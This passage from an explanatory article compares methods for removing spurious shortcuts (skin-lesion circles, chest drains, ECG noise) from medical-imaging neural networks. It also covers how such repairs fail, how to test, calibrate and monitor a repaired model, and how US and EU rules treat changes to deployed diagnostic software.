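| Repair | ResNet50 | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 28% | 85% / 25% | 81% / 27% |
| Penalty on marked regions | 84% / 51% | 82% / 73% | 77% / 59% |
| Penalty on the signal's direction | 86% / 76% | 82% / 64% | 81% / 31% |
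| Direction removed from every image | 82% / 59% | 42% / 58% | 81% / 30% |
| Direction removed only when needed, such as when the signal is present | 87% / 60% | 84% / 59% | 81% / 30% |

No repair was best for all three networks, and none fully restored accuracy on images with the circle. The penalty on the direction did better on the timestamp, raising accuracy from 62% to 96% in ResNet50 and from 67% to 95% in VGG16, but it had no effect on the vision transformer. It also raised ResNet50's accuracy on the brightened X-rays from 44% to 79%. Repairs that use marked regions can't fix errors caused by brightening.

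Overall accuracy on the ECGs was uninformative because, with the noise present, it was already 94% even though the network wrongly reported thickened heart muscle in 43% of tracings from patients without it. Removing the direction cut this false-positive rate to 2%, while the penalty on the direction cut it to 9% and the penalty on the marked second to only 32%.

The masks drawn by the program sometimes worked as well as exact masks. In VGG16, both raised accuracy on skin images with the circle to 73%, even though the program's masks overlapped poorly with the true circle. In ResNet50, the program's masks led to lower accuracy than exact masks (43% compared with 51%). The penalties also need careful tuning. The best λ for the penalty on the direction ranged from 10 to 5 trillion, depending on the network and dataset.

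Pahde and colleagues report repair results only for the signals they planted. They found and located real rulers, bandages and pacemakers, but didn't measure whether removing these signals improved diagnosis. Real signals may be harder to remove because they vary more and can be closely tied to the patient's condition.

### How a repair fails

A repaired model may start relying on a different spurious signal. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warned of this after auditing COVID-19 models that used several redundant shortcuts, and Müller and Berens give the same warning about their own methods. For example, balancing the data for drains doesn't necessarily balance it for the portable X-ray machines that staff use for very ill patients. Auditors should test the repaired model for every signal on their original list.

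An explanation can also improve while the model still depends on the signal. When Pahde and colleagues applied the penalty on the direction to the vision transformer, its measured sensitivity to the black circle fell from 1.47 to zero, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The network probably still had information about the circle in other directions. Gradients have a similar weakness because they measure the effect of tiny changes. A diagnosis might stay the same when a hospital tag becomes slightly brighter but change when the tag is removed.

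The reverse happened with the ECGs. After the penalty on the marked second, that second's share of the heat map rose from 48% to 57%, but the model made fewer false alarms. A heat map is therefore poor evidence of whether a repair worked.

Some repairs remove useful information. Removing the direction representing the circle from every image cut VGG16's accuracy on ordinary skin images from 85% to 42%, presumably because that direction also carried evidence about the lesions. Editing only selected images avoided this loss.

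Finally, the expert may forbid the model from using a region that contains real evidence. For the skin photographs, Koebler and colleagues' critic treated everything outside the lesion as irrelevant, which removed bandages, shadows and reflections. The same rule would be a mistake in a model for actinic keratosis, where sun damage in the surrounding skin may be real evidence. Similarly, a drain can lie across the edge of a collapsed lung, so marking the drain as irrelevant may hide part of the disease.

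### Accepting the repaired model

Developers should set the acceptance limits before the repair, then test the new model on patients they did not use to choose or tune it. Overall accuracy alone can lead them to reject a good repair. Suppose the test includes 200 patients with a collapsed lung, and the repair changes the number found as follows:

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Found before | Found after |
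|---|---|---|
| 160 with a drain | 144 (90%) | 124 (78%) |
| 40 without a drain | 18 (45%) | 30 (75%) |
| All 200 | 162 (81%) | 154 (77%) |

Overall sensitivity falls by 4 percentage points, but the model finds 12 more of the patients who most need it. The developers also need to check specificity in both groups, since a model can find more disease by flagging more people. Forty patients are too few for a precise estimate, so a hospital may want to collect more cases before it relies on the result.

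Next, the developers should add and erase drains again, as in the audit, preferably with a different editing program from any they used for the repair. If the repair worked, few predictions should change. They can also build a test set of real images in which the correlation between the signal and the disease is the reverse of that in the training data, as Müller and Berens did.

A repaired model needs to be tested at an outside hospital because the repair can be tailored too closely to one hospital's patients. For instance, many of the networks that erred equally often across groups in Boston did not do so elsewhere. The outside data should include patients without the signal, and the developers should check whether the new hospital has the same shortcut.

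Developers should check calibration separately, especially after reweighting. In the weighted chest-drain data, half of the patients have a collapsed lung. But the model is meant for patients without a drain, and only 40 of those 800 have a collapsed lung. If the model learned no other differences between the weighted data and these patients, developers can correct its probabilities by multiplying the odds by 40/760. A score of 50% then becomes 5%, and a score of 80% becomes about 17%. They should confirm on new patients that about 17% of those with a corrected score of 17% have a collapsed lung.

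Monitoring has to continue after release because equipment, treatment and patients change. Every few months, a hospital could use confirmed diagnoses to compare the model's sensitivity and false alarms with and without each known signal. It should also repeat the audit when it buys a scanner or changes how staff prepare patients. If the hospital keeps the previous version of the model, it can switch back if the new one fails, provided the old one is safe to use.

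### Changing a product already in use

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. However, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely risks and benefits. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Regular retraining on new X-rays could fit such a plan, but repairing an unforeseen shortcut might not.

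In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews most diagnostic software under the Medical Device Regulation. The manufacturer may have to notify this body or get its approval before making a substantial change, depending on the device's risk class. The AI Act separately requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the manufacturer specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

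A hospital that retrains a purchased model may take on some of the manufacturer's legal duties. The hospital should normally report the fault to the manufacturer instead, and restrict the model's use for the affected patients until a tested repair is available.
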